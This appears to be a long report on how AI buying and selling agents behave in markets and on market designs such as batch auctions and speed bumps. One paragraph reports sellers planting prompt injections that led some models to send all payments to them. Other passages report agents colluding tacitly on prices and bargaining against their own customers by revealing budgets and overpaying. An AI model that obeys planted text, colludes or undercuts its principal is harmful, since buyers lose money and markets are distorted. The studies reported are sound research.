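Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but its results didn't improve. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable restaurants gives the model more irrelevant text to process and makes a bad offer more likely to arrive first.

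### The advantage of replying first

Early proposals matter because the buyer agents usually chose the first one, which the researchers call first-proposal bias. Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some versions of the test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that response speed has a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality, but their test can't show that. The ratio is how often agents took the first proposal divided by how often they took the third. It doesn't measure how much cheaper or better a late offer must be before an agent will wait for it, and if all the offers are equally good, taking the first does no harm. The ratio was also below 10 in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

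Even so, the bias has much the same effect as time priority. The first restaurant to reply in Microsoft's market usually won because the buyer agent didn't wait for others, although no rule favored the earliest proposal. Sellers in such a market would race to make an offer, rather than to accept a good one as traders on an exchange do.

Suppose agents order 1,000 meals a day and a restaurant earns $5 on each. If the agents compare offers, restaurants have to compete for that $5,000 with lower prices or better food. If the agents accept the first offer, the fastest restaurant gets the money, and it can raise its prices somewhat without losing orders. A restaurant might become the fastest by replacing its AI agent with a simple program that sends a standard proposal within milliseconds.

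No such race occurred in the experiment, because the agents didn't learn from one purchase to the next. One may not occur in practice either, because a company that supplies buyer agents has a reason to remove a bias that costs its customers money. It could use an ordinary program to hold proposals until several have arrived, then show them to the language model together. That is much easier than persuading an exchange to give up time priority.

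### List position and concentrated choices

Newer models have replaced all those in Microsoft's study. Several later tests used 2026 models, but they varied the order of a list, not the order in which offers arrived. Models that favor the first offer don't always favor a particular position in a list. In Microsoft's market, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the first proposal, but they chose almost evenly among three identical restaurants regardless of their position in the search results.

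Position mattered much more on a simulated shopping page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page with eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled the products and their prices, ratings and labels. All three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

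A seller who moved to the top row could roughly double the price without losing sales to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data, the format that a shop would send to an agent directly. If these preferences persist, sellers will compete for the top row, and the shop that controls the page can charge them for it.

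The models also concentrated their purchases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time, and some stapler brands never sold. If 1,000 customers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same general request, it would pick that watch for about 450 of them, so agents can create a shortage of one product even when the page is full of reasonable alternatives. A model update can also shift demand suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and market shares changed substantially.

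Capable models seem to be less influenced by the order of options when the options clearly differ. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models pairs of New York hotels and presented every pair in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, weighed price and quality, though they differed widely in how much they valued each. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

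When options are the same, their order in a list can determine which one an AI agent chooses. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which mainly tested two small versions of GPT-5.4, presented pairs of software tools with identical descriptions. The first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, although Claude favored the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), an audit of AI shoppers, also reports a strong bias toward options listed first.

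How long a model reasons probably explains part of the variation. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning. A cheap agent that answers quickly is therefore more likely to favor a well-placed product than one that reasons longer. The agents in the study also looked at more products than human shoppers do.

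Making the first offer can help an agent even when the other side doesn't accept it. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced the opening offers on the other side. If a seller opened with a high price, buyers' first bids clustered around it, even though they could have started much lower and revised their bids later.

### Sellers who write for AI agents

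Sellers can also compete through the text that agents read. Allouah and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new text significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of cases, by as much as 23.6 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the rest. In *Advertising to Agents*, adding several phrases of praise to a tool's description raised its share by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a specification the agent could check.

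Some restaurants in Microsoft's market claimed false awards, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others hid text in their listings that looked like instructions to the agent, a trick called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating restaurant.

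This kind of competition has no close counterpart in the records of stock exchanges or ticket sales, where bots respond to a price or an open checkout. If agents choose by wording, sellers will spend money on wording. Much of that money could be wasted, like money spent on a faster cable, because it moves sales from one restaurant to another without improving the meals.

### Stronger agents get better deals

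Tomašev and colleagues expected people with more capable agents to get better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having nine models bargain in pairs over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

In a bargaining test of nine AI models, the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. When two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, bargained with each other, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. Compared with that pairing, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less. These averages give most weight to real estate, where the sums are largest. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

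Some agents bargained against their own customers' interests. Buyer agents with large budgets settled sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. Some revealed the budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Other agents, especially weaker ones with small budgets, kept asking for a discount after the seller had given a final price, until they reached the experiment's 30-round limit. Their persistence didn't help them, although Shahidi and colleagues list endless patience among the advantages of AI agents.

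Agents have also traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee received a budget of $100 and was interviewed by Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then posted offers and bargained in the company's chat system without asking them for approval. The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, for things such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

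The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus sellers received $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

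Employees hardly noticed the difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices.

This is good evidence that the model matters, but it comes from colleagues trading small items in a market run by the company that makes both models. The employees exchanged goods only for deals made in a version where everyone had Opus, so they never carried out the deals that involved Haiku. The trial also couldn't show whether faster agents do better, because the system gave agents their turns in random order.

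Specialized programs may still bargain better than language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom programs that used probability to decide what to offer. The custom programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. People and language models did about equally well as groups, but the language models traded more cautiously. Someone competing for a valuable prize might therefore do better with a purpose-built bot than with a general AI agent.

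### Honest and strategic answers

Some markets assign places by asking people to rank their choices. Under the Boston mechanism, each school first admits students who ranked it first. A student who puts a popular school at the top and doesn't get in may find that their second choice is already full, so students can sometimes do better by listing a safer school first. Other methods are strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by giving a false ranking.

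*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models under the Boston mechanism, which can reward false rankings, and under strategy-proof rules, which never do. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents gave false rankings when they stood to gain from it. Strategy-proof rules worked even better with the agents than with people, who sometimes misreport their preferences even when they can't gain by it.

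These results support Inverso and colleagues' argument that an agent's behavior depends on the market's rules as well as its training. They also fit Shah and colleagues' simulated auctions, in which language models bid late mainly when the deadline was fixed. Records of bots are therefore most useful for predicting how AI agents will respond to a rule that rewards a particular behavior. They are less useful for predicting mistakes such as preferring the first offer or the top row, which a bot that follows a fixed program has no reason to make.

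### Races that last seconds or minutes

A language model takes far longer to read its input and write an answer than a trading bot takes to run a fixed calculation. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long. A model took seconds to rank a set of search results in one step. When the same model could look things up on the web first, ranking took minutes and cost 5 to 10 times as much. The task was to find scientific data, but a shopping agent that visits several sites works in much the same way.

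The fastest bots on the London Stock Exchange needed about 29 microseconds to respond to a message. An AI agent that takes three seconds is about 100,000 times slower, so it has no chance of beating them. But slow agents can still race each other, because winning only requires being faster than the rivals. If five AI agents are watching for a canceled restaurant booking and the fastest takes 20 seconds, an agent that takes 21 seconds misses the booking.

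A customer who wants to win that race can pay for a faster model or have the agent reason for less time. Wadi and Ma's results suggest that an agent that reasons less is more easily swayed by the order of a list, and it may also misread what the customer wants. A race among AI agents could therefore waste money and also lower the quality of their decisions, a problem that firms on stock exchanges don't face in the same form.

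Agents can also avoid the delay by preparing in advance. An agent could spend several minutes finding out which restaurants a customer likes, then write a short program that checks for a table twice a second and books the first one that meets its conditions. The language model would finish its slow work before the race starts, and the race would again be between bots. There could be many more of them, since people who can't program could have one written for them. In the model of Budish and colleagues, making speed cheaper doesn't reduce total spending on it.

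That step depends on what the customer and the shop allow. A program that must ask the customer to approve a payment is only as fast as the customer, and a shop can block programs that check its pages too often. Without these limits, an operator should expect attempts to arrive within milliseconds of one another, even if every customer uses a slow AI agent. Slow agents can also cause crash feedback. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents deepened a crash while making only one decision every four minutes.

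### Programs that learn not to compete

Unlike racing bots, which compete too hard, programs that learn from experience may compete too little. Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes joint experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating or being told to cooperate.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an estimate of the profit from every action in every situation. After a trade, it adjusted the estimate for that action toward the profit it made. It usually picked the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, and it experimented less over time.

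In the simulated market, the programs act as speculators who learn what an asset is worth before others do. Suppose two of them know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price they both pay by $1. (These numbers are invented.) Each can buy either 2,500 or 3,500 shares:

| What the two programs buy | Price | Profit of the first | Profit of the second |
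|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 2,500 | $105 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| The first buys 3,500, the second 2,500 | $106 | $14,000 | $10,000 |
| Both buy 3,500 | $107 | $10,500 | $10,500 |

If they trade only once, each earns more by buying 3,500 shares, whatever the other does. Each then makes $10,500, but could have made $12,500 if both had bought fewer. Competition lowers their profits and moves the price closer to the share's true value.

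Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which programs end up holding back. The first is punishment, which appears when the market has little noise, meaning few random orders from other traders. If one program buys 3,500 shares while the other buys 2,500, the price reaches $106 instead of $105, and the other program responds by trading aggressively in later rounds. The first program earns $1,500 more in that round than if both had bought 2,500, but $2,000 less in every round in which both buy 3,500. After enough such experiences, both programs learn to buy 2,500.

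The second way is a shared learning error, which appears when there is a lot of noise. A program may buy 3,500 shares just as other traders happen to push the price to $111, and lose money. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading and rarely tries it again, even though the loss was bad luck. When all the programs make this error, they all trade cautiously without any threat of punishment. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

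At moderate levels of noise, the programs didn't collude. A likely reason is that random orders make it hard to detect when a rival has stopped colluding, while bad luck is not yet common enough to train every program not to compete.

Either kind of collusion makes the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In a second set of experiments, programs that could plan ahead responded to good news by pushing the price above the asset's true value and then selling to traders who buy whatever is rising. Regulators usually look for evidence that traders communicated or intended to collude, and Goldstein argues that this approach may fail with programs that do neither.

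Goldstein considers the experiments a reliable guide to real markets because such programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That removes one difference, but in real markets new firms also enter, traders use different methods, and conditions change before a program has finished learning. The experiments show that collusion without communication is possible, but they don't estimate how common it is.

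### Language models that set prices

AI agents built on language models don't normally learn this way. Their maker trains the model beforehand, and an agent knows about past trades only if it can read a record of them. An agent that sets a shop's prices every day can keep such a record, but a shopping agent that starts every task afresh can't punish a seller for last week's behavior. Sellers' agents are therefore more likely to collude than shoppers' agents.

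In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level even though the instructions didn't mention collusion, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' apparent concern about starting a price war seems to have been part of the reason. Language models' training data includes accounts of price wars, so they may need much less experience than Q-learning programs before they refrain from cutting prices. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and collusion is unusually easy in a simulated market with a few fixed firms.

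Sellers might also profit together from the weaknesses of buyer agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models collusion that exploits these agents' biases, such as their preference for certain positions in a list.

### When to expect racing and when to expect collusion

The two forecasts apply to different conditions:

| Condition | Favors racing | Favors collusion |
|---|---|---|
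| How rivals divide the prize | The first takes all of it | Each gets a share, which grows if all hold back |
| Number of rivals | Many, or anyone can join | Few, and newcomers face obstacles |
| How often they meet | Once, or under changing identities | Repeatedly |
| What each can observe | Little about who acted or why | Prices that reveal when a rival breaks ranks |
| What the agents remember | Nothing from earlier tasks | Their past results |

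The last three conditions in the right-hand column matter mainly for punishment. Shared learning errors require only that programs learn from their results in the same flawed way, even if they can't observe one another. These errors could become more common if many firms buy their pricing software from one supplier.

The London races show that having a few regular rivals isn't enough for collusion. The six firms that won most of the races met repeatedly but kept racing, probably because of how the prize is divided. In the example with two speculators, a program that stops colluding raises its profit from $12,500 to $14,000. If six equally fast firms all agreed to slow down, each would win one race in six, but a firm that secretly stayed fast could win nearly all of them. Even if the six kept the agreement, a seventh firm could enter and take the prize.

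Collusion and racing can also occur in the same market. Suppose restaurants' pricing agents learn to charge $24 for a meal that would cost $20 under competition. Each order then brings in $4 more profit. If buyer agents accept the first proposal they receive, the fastest restaurant gets the order, so higher prices would give every restaurant more reason to spend money on replying first.

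## Batch auctions: when to collect orders and clear them together

A company that supplies buyer agents can keep them from taking the first offer by holding proposals until several arrive. A batch auction builds the same wait into the market's rules. The operator collects orders over an interval, ignores which came first, and clears them together at one price. In 2015, Budish and colleagues proposed that stock exchanges replace continuous trading with batch auctions held at intervals of 0.1 to 1 second.

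### How a batch clears

Each auction follows the same steps:

1. Traders send bids and offers during the interval, and nobody sees anyone else's.
2. When the interval ends, the operator sorts the bids from highest to lowest and the offers from lowest to highest.
3. Starting at the top of both lists, the operator pairs each bid with an offer and stops at the first pair in which the bid is lower than the offer. Supply and demand cross at this point.
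4. All the pairs above that point trade at a single price.
5. If orders at exactly that price compete for too few shares, the operator divides the shares among them by a tie-breaking rule.

Suppose four buyers and four sellers each want to trade one share:

| Place in the list | Bid | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.05 | $9.97 | Trade |
| 2 | $10.03 | $10.00 | Trade |
| 3 | $10.01 | $10.02 | No trade |
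| 4 | $9.99 | $10.04 | No trade |

Two shares can trade at any price from $10.01 to $10.02. Below $10.01, three buyers would want a share but only two sellers would sell. Above $10.02, there would be three sellers but only two buyers. If the operator picks the midpoint, $10.015, the highest bidder pays 3.5 cents less than they bid, and the seller with the lowest ask receives 4.5 cents more than they asked.

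Traders gain little by hiding what they are willing to pay. The second buyer could bid $10.015 instead of $10.03 and lower the price by a quarter of a cent, but might miss the trade if another buyer turned up. With hundreds of orders in the batch, one bid would hardly move the price.

In a continuous market, the result would depend on the order in which bids and offers arrived, and more trades can produce a smaller total gain. Suppose the offer at $9.97 comes first and the bid at $10.01 takes it. The bid at $10.03 then takes the offer at $10.00, and the bid at $10.05 takes the offer at $10.02. There are now three trades instead of two, but the total gain, which is the most the buyers would have paid minus the least the sellers would have accepted, is 10 cents instead of 11.

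### Why a small lead stops mattering

Suppose one firm reacts to news in 50 microseconds and another in 150. If the news comes earlier than 150 microseconds before the auction closes, both firms get their orders in. If it comes in the last 50 microseconds, neither does. The faster firm has an advantage only during the 100 microseconds in between, which is 0.1% of a 100-millisecond interval. More generally:

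share of news for which the lead matters = lead ÷ interval

With an interval of one millisecond, the same lead would matter for 10% of news. With five seconds, it would matter for 0.002%.

When several firms arrive in time, they compete on price. In the earlier example, the first buyer to reach a stale quote of $10.02 on a share now worth $10.10 gains eight cents. In a batch auction, a buyer who bids $10.05 loses to one who bids $10.08, so the share sells for nearly $10.10. The seller loses almost nothing even without canceling the offer, so it no longer needs a wider spread to cover the risk of selling at a stale price.

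This protection requires at least two buyers in the same batch. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2016), very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in time. With no rival bidder, that trader can profit from the stale price much as on an ordinary exchange.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Major exchanges have not adopted the proposal, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out, so the best test comes from an exchange that abandoned batch auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, about the 15th largest in the world, used to clear trades in batches, by the end every five seconds. On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading.

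If batches protect investors from speed races, trading should have become more expensive after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that it did for large companies. They studied the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks from November 2019 to January 2020 and again from May to July 2020. To separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic, they matched each stock to a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility.

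The researchers split the spread that traders paid into two parts. The first is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, which includes losses on stale quotes. It averaged 4.66 basis points before the switch and 8.43 after. Adjusted for the change in Korea and other influences, the rise was 36%. The second part is what the market maker keeps to cover its remaining costs and profit. It fell from 17.73 basis points to 15.07, perhaps because a market maker holding unwanted shares no longer had to wait for the next auction to sell them. Overall, the researchers estimate that the spread rose by 5.1%.

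The 36% figure is more reliable than the 5.1%. In basis points, the adjusted estimates show the first part rising by 1.7 and the second falling by 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. The researchers estimated each change separately on rescaled data, so the figures need not add up exactly, but the net effect was evidently small compared with either change.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, estimating that the switch saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion New Taiwan dollars a year. Citadel Securities is a trading firm that profits from continuous trading.

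| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 100 largest | All listed stocks |
| Periods | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | A full year before and after March 23, 2020 |
| Comparison | Matched Korean stocks | Hong Kong's exchange |
| Measure of the spread | Trade prices against the midpoint of the best quotes or leftover orders | Price movements over two minutes |
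| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Down |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The two studies probably disagree about costs because they measured the spread differently. Auctions have no posted spread, so both studies needed a substitute. Indriawan and colleagues used the best prices among the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities used two-minute volatility, which fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. Treated as a spread, that volatility is only about 1.5 basis points, while the gap between the best leftover orders in the 100 largest stocks averaged 23 basis points. Volatility also depends on the amount of news, so it is a poor measure of what traders pay.

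The lower estimate of savings is the fall in volatility, less than a tenth of a basis point, multiplied by the value of a year's trading. It is not adjusted for Hong Kong, so anything else that reduced volatility in Taiwan that year is counted as a benefit of the switch.

The choice of comparison market matters most for volatility. Citadel Securities' supposed 18% improvement combines a 5.5% fall in volatility in Taiwan with a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong, so most of it comes from the rise in Hong Kong. Its "before" year also ends with the first weeks of the pandemic crash, which made trading under the auctions look more volatile. Indriawan and colleagues left those weeks out of their main comparison and found much the same effect on costs when they included them.

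Both studies may be right about the number of shares available. Continuous trading could have left slightly fewer shares at the best price and many more at the prices just behind it, which would help someone placing a large order more than someone buying a few shares. Both studies also find that volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues think races for stale quotes produced much of the extra trading. Neither study can fully isolate the effect of the switch, because the exchange introduced new types of orders on the same day.

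Company size helps explain a third result. Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), as summarized by Aldridge, found that continuous trading made the stocks of small and medium-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more accurate. It had only a marginal effect on price accuracy for large companies. This fits the results for the 100 largest stocks, where costs rose for the most heavily traded but not for the least traded third. Races are rarer in less traded stocks, so batch auctions prevent fewer losses there.

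Lee and his co-authors also found that faster traders captured more of the gains and that individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. A market can therefore become more liquid while its slowest participants do worse. An operator whose customers are mostly individuals might reasonably keep batch auctions even if they make trading less efficient on average.

Taiwan is good evidence that batches reduce losses to faster traders in busy stocks, but the saving for investors seems much smaller than the 17% that Aquilina and colleagues calculated for London. One reason may be that Taiwan's batches lasted five seconds, which leaves a market maker stuck with unwanted shares for much longer than a tenth of a second would. Shorter batches might keep most of the protection at a lower cost, but no exchange of Taiwan's size has tried them for all its trading.

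### Europe's auctions with borrowed prices

In Europe, batch auctions, usually called periodic auctions, run alongside continuous trading. They made up 13% of share trading in April 2026, compared with 52% for ordinary continuous trading, according to the trading firm Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026). ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, reports that continuous trading on public order books lost market share between 2022 and 2025, partly to these auctions.

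The popularity of these auctions is weak evidence that batches can replace an ordinary exchange, because most of the auctions don't set their own prices. Aldridge reports that ESMA's 2019 review found that 99.9% of orders in them were pegged, meaning traders had tied their prices to a reference price from another market. About 80% traded at the midpoint of the spread on the continuous market.

If every order in the four-buyer example used the London midpoint as its price, the auction would have no bids to sort and no crossing to find, so it would only match quantities. If the copied price is out of date, a fast trader can profit from it, as already happens in dark pools.

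Many traders also seem to have come to the auctions to avoid a different rule, the EU's 2018 cap on dark-pool trading in each share. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, concluded that the growth of periodic auctions came largely from shares that had hit the cap. FESE (2019), a federation of European exchanges that compete with the venues running these auctions, agreed.

The auctions may reduce losses to better-informed traders even when they take their prices from other markets. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links the auctions to such a reduction, but it was too small to offset the harm that the dark-trading restrictions did to liquidity.

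Taiwan's batches set their own prices because nearly all trading in its stocks took place on one exchange. An operator that adds a batch auction alongside a continuous, first-come, first-served market should expect the batch to copy that market's prices and bots to keep racing there. In 2021 Cboe, a US exchange company, received approval to add batch auctions to one of its smaller stock exchanges while keeping the continuous order book running.

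### Batches on blockchains

Ethereum also handles transactions in groups, called blocks. But block builders choose the order of transactions within a block, and trades in the same block can take place one after another at different prices, so going first is still valuable.

Suppose a customer's pending order to buy a token at the market price is publicly visible. A bot pays the block builder to place a purchase just before it and a sale just after. The bot's purchase raises the price from $10.00 to $10.10, the customer's raises it to $10.20, and the bot then sells at a profit at the customer's expense. If every trade in the block happened at one price, the bot would buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. Canidio and Fritsch (2023), whom Aldridge cites, propose batch trading as a response to this tactic.

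A single price doesn't remove all of the builder's power. A builder that can read the orders before closing the batch can leave some out, or add one of its own to move the price. A shop or marketplace that runs batches for AI agents while selling its own goods there can do the same. Preventing this requires keeping the orders secret from the operator as well until the interval ends.

### How long to collect orders

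A short interval between auctions leaves some of the speed race in place, and a long one lets prices go out of date. Aldridge therefore describes the total cost as U-shaped, with the best interval in the middle. In a model that Aldridge summarizes, Du and Zhu (2017) find that the best interval depends on how news arrives. The market should clear as often as news comes if it comes on a schedule, as monthly jobs reports do, but far more often than news comes if it comes at random, so that traders can respond promptly.

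Twu and Wang (2017), in *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, studied Taiwan's market as it cut the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds in 2010 to 5 seconds at the end of 2014. Prices were most efficient at 25 seconds and most stable at 10, and trades moved the price least at 5. An operator that cares most about stability would therefore choose 10 seconds, but Twu and Wang ranked 5 seconds first when they weighted the three measures equally. They also used Du and Zhu's model and another to estimate that the ideal interval for Taiwan would have been about 2 seconds.

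Shorter intervals also produced emptier auctions. About 80% of auctions led to a trade when the interval was 25 seconds, but only 37% did when it was 5 seconds. Fewer orders arrive in a shorter interval, and traders seem to hold back when another auction is seconds away. Tseng, who studied two of the same interval cuts, found that institutions split their orders into smaller pieces, especially at 5 seconds. In a nearly empty auction, one order can move the price sharply, and a fast trader is less likely to face a rival.

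Taiwan still clears odd lots, which are orders for fewer than 1,000 shares, at intervals. Focus Taiwan reported in July 2026 that the exchange planned to shorten the intervals. A proposal for one-second matching still needed regulators' approval in August, according to Taiwan News.

Theorists disagree about intermediate intervals. Haas and Zoican (2016), in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, argue that batch auctions can make trading more expensive than on a continuous market unless the auctions are very frequent or very infrequent. In their model, quotes still go stale if an auction clears before market makers have processed the news.

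Batch auctions can also hurt traders by making them wait. In a simulation in Aldridge's *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), traders on an ordinary exchange were 52% better off in total than those in a batch auction, partly because batches make even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. The harm from waiting depends on the length of the interval. In a 100-millisecond auction, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which few investors would pay to avoid.

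Short batches probably won't prevent crashes, so an exchange that uses them would still need trading halts. In *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan (2022) took a sequence of orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches instead. One-second batches gave nearly the same trades and prices, while one-minute batches made crashes much less severe. This method can't capture how traders would change their orders if they knew the rule had changed. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), a theoretical paper, concludes that the market would have to clear even less often, about once an hour.

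AI agents need much longer intervals than trading bots. Suppose a simple bot reacts to news almost instantly and an AI agent takes 20 seconds. By the formula above, the bot's lead matters for 20% of news events if the interval is 100 seconds, and for 2% if it is 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). With a 10-second interval, the agent would always be at least one auction behind.

The operator may not need to protect every slow agent this thoroughly. A seller with a slow agent and an outdated price still gets a fair price if several bots bid against one another. A buyer with a slow agent misses the trade, so the batch interval matters more to buyers in this case. A 17-minute batch means an average wait of more than eight minutes, which is fine for someone renting a house for next summer but too long for someone who needs a taxi.

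### What to disclose

If the operator shows orders as they come in, traders have a reason to wait until the last moment, as bidders do on eBay. Taiwan hid orders during each interval, then published the number of shares traded and the unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side, which is close to what Budish and colleagues recommend.

Citadel Securities objects that traders in a sealed auction can't tell whether an order is likely to go through. An AI agent facing the same uncertainty might bid for an item in several markets at once and end up with more than one. It could avoid this by bidding in one auction at a time, but it would have to wait for each result.

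Too much secrecy can also keep traders from knowing that an auction is happening. In 2019, ESMA said that any periodic auction system should tell traders when an auction has started, because otherwise they wouldn't know to respond. The London trading platform Turquoise runs its auctions at random moments every few seconds. Random timing makes it harder to place an order at the last instant, but also harder to plan a trade that depends on another one.

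Eibelshäuser and Smetak, in *Frequent batch auctions and informed trading*, show in a model that sealed orders also let market makers charge more than their costs when some investors know more than others, even if the market makers compete. They propose letting traders make an order depend on the imbalance in the auction. A market maker could, for example, offer 100 shares at $10.02 only if buyers want at least 100 more shares than other sellers are offering. This keeps individual orders secret, but it makes bidding more complicated for ordinary traders.

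### How to break ties

Suppose buyers want 20 shares at the clearing price of $10.00, and two sellers at exactly that price offer 25 shares each. Under pro-rata sharing, which Budish and colleagues suggest, each sells the same fraction of their order, or 10 shares. But if one seller wants to sell 25 shares and offers 75, that seller sells 15 and the other sells 5. Citadel Securities raises this fair objection. If both sellers inflate their orders, neither gains and the published figures exaggerate supply. The operator can discourage this by making every order binding, so that a seller who offers 75 shares may have to deliver all of them.

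Drawing orders at random rewards traders for submitting many orders rather than large ones. A seller can split one order for 25 shares into 25 orders, or spread them over several accounts if the operator allows only one draw per account. Filling the earliest orders first would bring back the speed race within each batch. One compromise is to fill orders left over from previous auctions before new ones. A lead of a few microseconds then rarely matters, although traders still gain by posting orders early and leaving them in place.

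Smaller price steps make ties less common. If prices move in whole cents, five firms bidding for a stale quote on a share worth $10.10 may all bid $10.09, and the tie-breaking rule determines which firm gains the last cent. With steps of a hundredth of a cent, they can outbid one another until the winner gains almost nothing. If the seller fixes the price, as a concert promoter usually does, every order ties and the tie-breaking rule alone determines who gets a ticket.

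## Speed bumps and auctions for priority

Few exchanges have been willing to switch to batch auctions. Others have kept continuous trading and added a speed bump, a short delay on some or all incoming orders. An operator can also leave the profit from trading first in place and hold a priority auction, in which traders bid for the right to go first for a set period. The main real-world test of a priority auction ran on Arbitrum, a blockchain network, from April 2025 to September 2026.

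### One stale quote under three kinds of delay

Suppose a market maker's offer at $10.02 goes stale when news makes the share worth $10.10. A rival's bot gets an order to the exchange 50 microseconds after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives after 150. Whether a speed bump saves the offer depends on which messages it delays:

| Rule | Bot's order takes effect after | Offer canceled or repriced after | Who wins |
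|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 microseconds | 150 microseconds | Bot |
| Uniform delay of 350, ordinary offer | 400 | 500 | Bot |
| Uniform delay of 350, offer repriced by the exchange | 400 | 200 | Market maker |
| Selective delay of 350 on orders that would trade at once | 400 | 150 | Market maker |
| Random delay of up to 1,000 on each message | 50 to 1,050 | 150 to 1,150 | Bot, about 60% of the time |

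A uniform delay slows both messages equally, so the bot still arrives 100 microseconds ahead. Aldridge notes that IEX, a US stock exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This delay protects only traders who use pegged orders, whose prices follow the best quotes on other exchanges. IEX updates those prices itself, without the delay. If an update takes 200 microseconds, the offer has moved before the bot's order takes effect.

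A selective delay holds up the bot's order but not the market maker's cancellation. It works if it is longer than the bot's lead in reaction time, which is 100 microseconds in this example.

A random delay makes a small lead less valuable. If each message gets a random delay of up to 10,000 microseconds, the bot beats the market maker only 51% of the time. But a stale quote usually attracts several bots. With five equally fast bots and a random delay of up to 1,000 microseconds, the market maker cancels in time in only 9% of races. In the rest, one of the bots still collects the eight cents, so the delay mainly changes which bot wins. Bots can also gain by sending extra messages. If every copy of an order gets its own delay, a single bot that sends ten copies beats the market maker 97% of the time.

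### IEX, Alpha and Eurex

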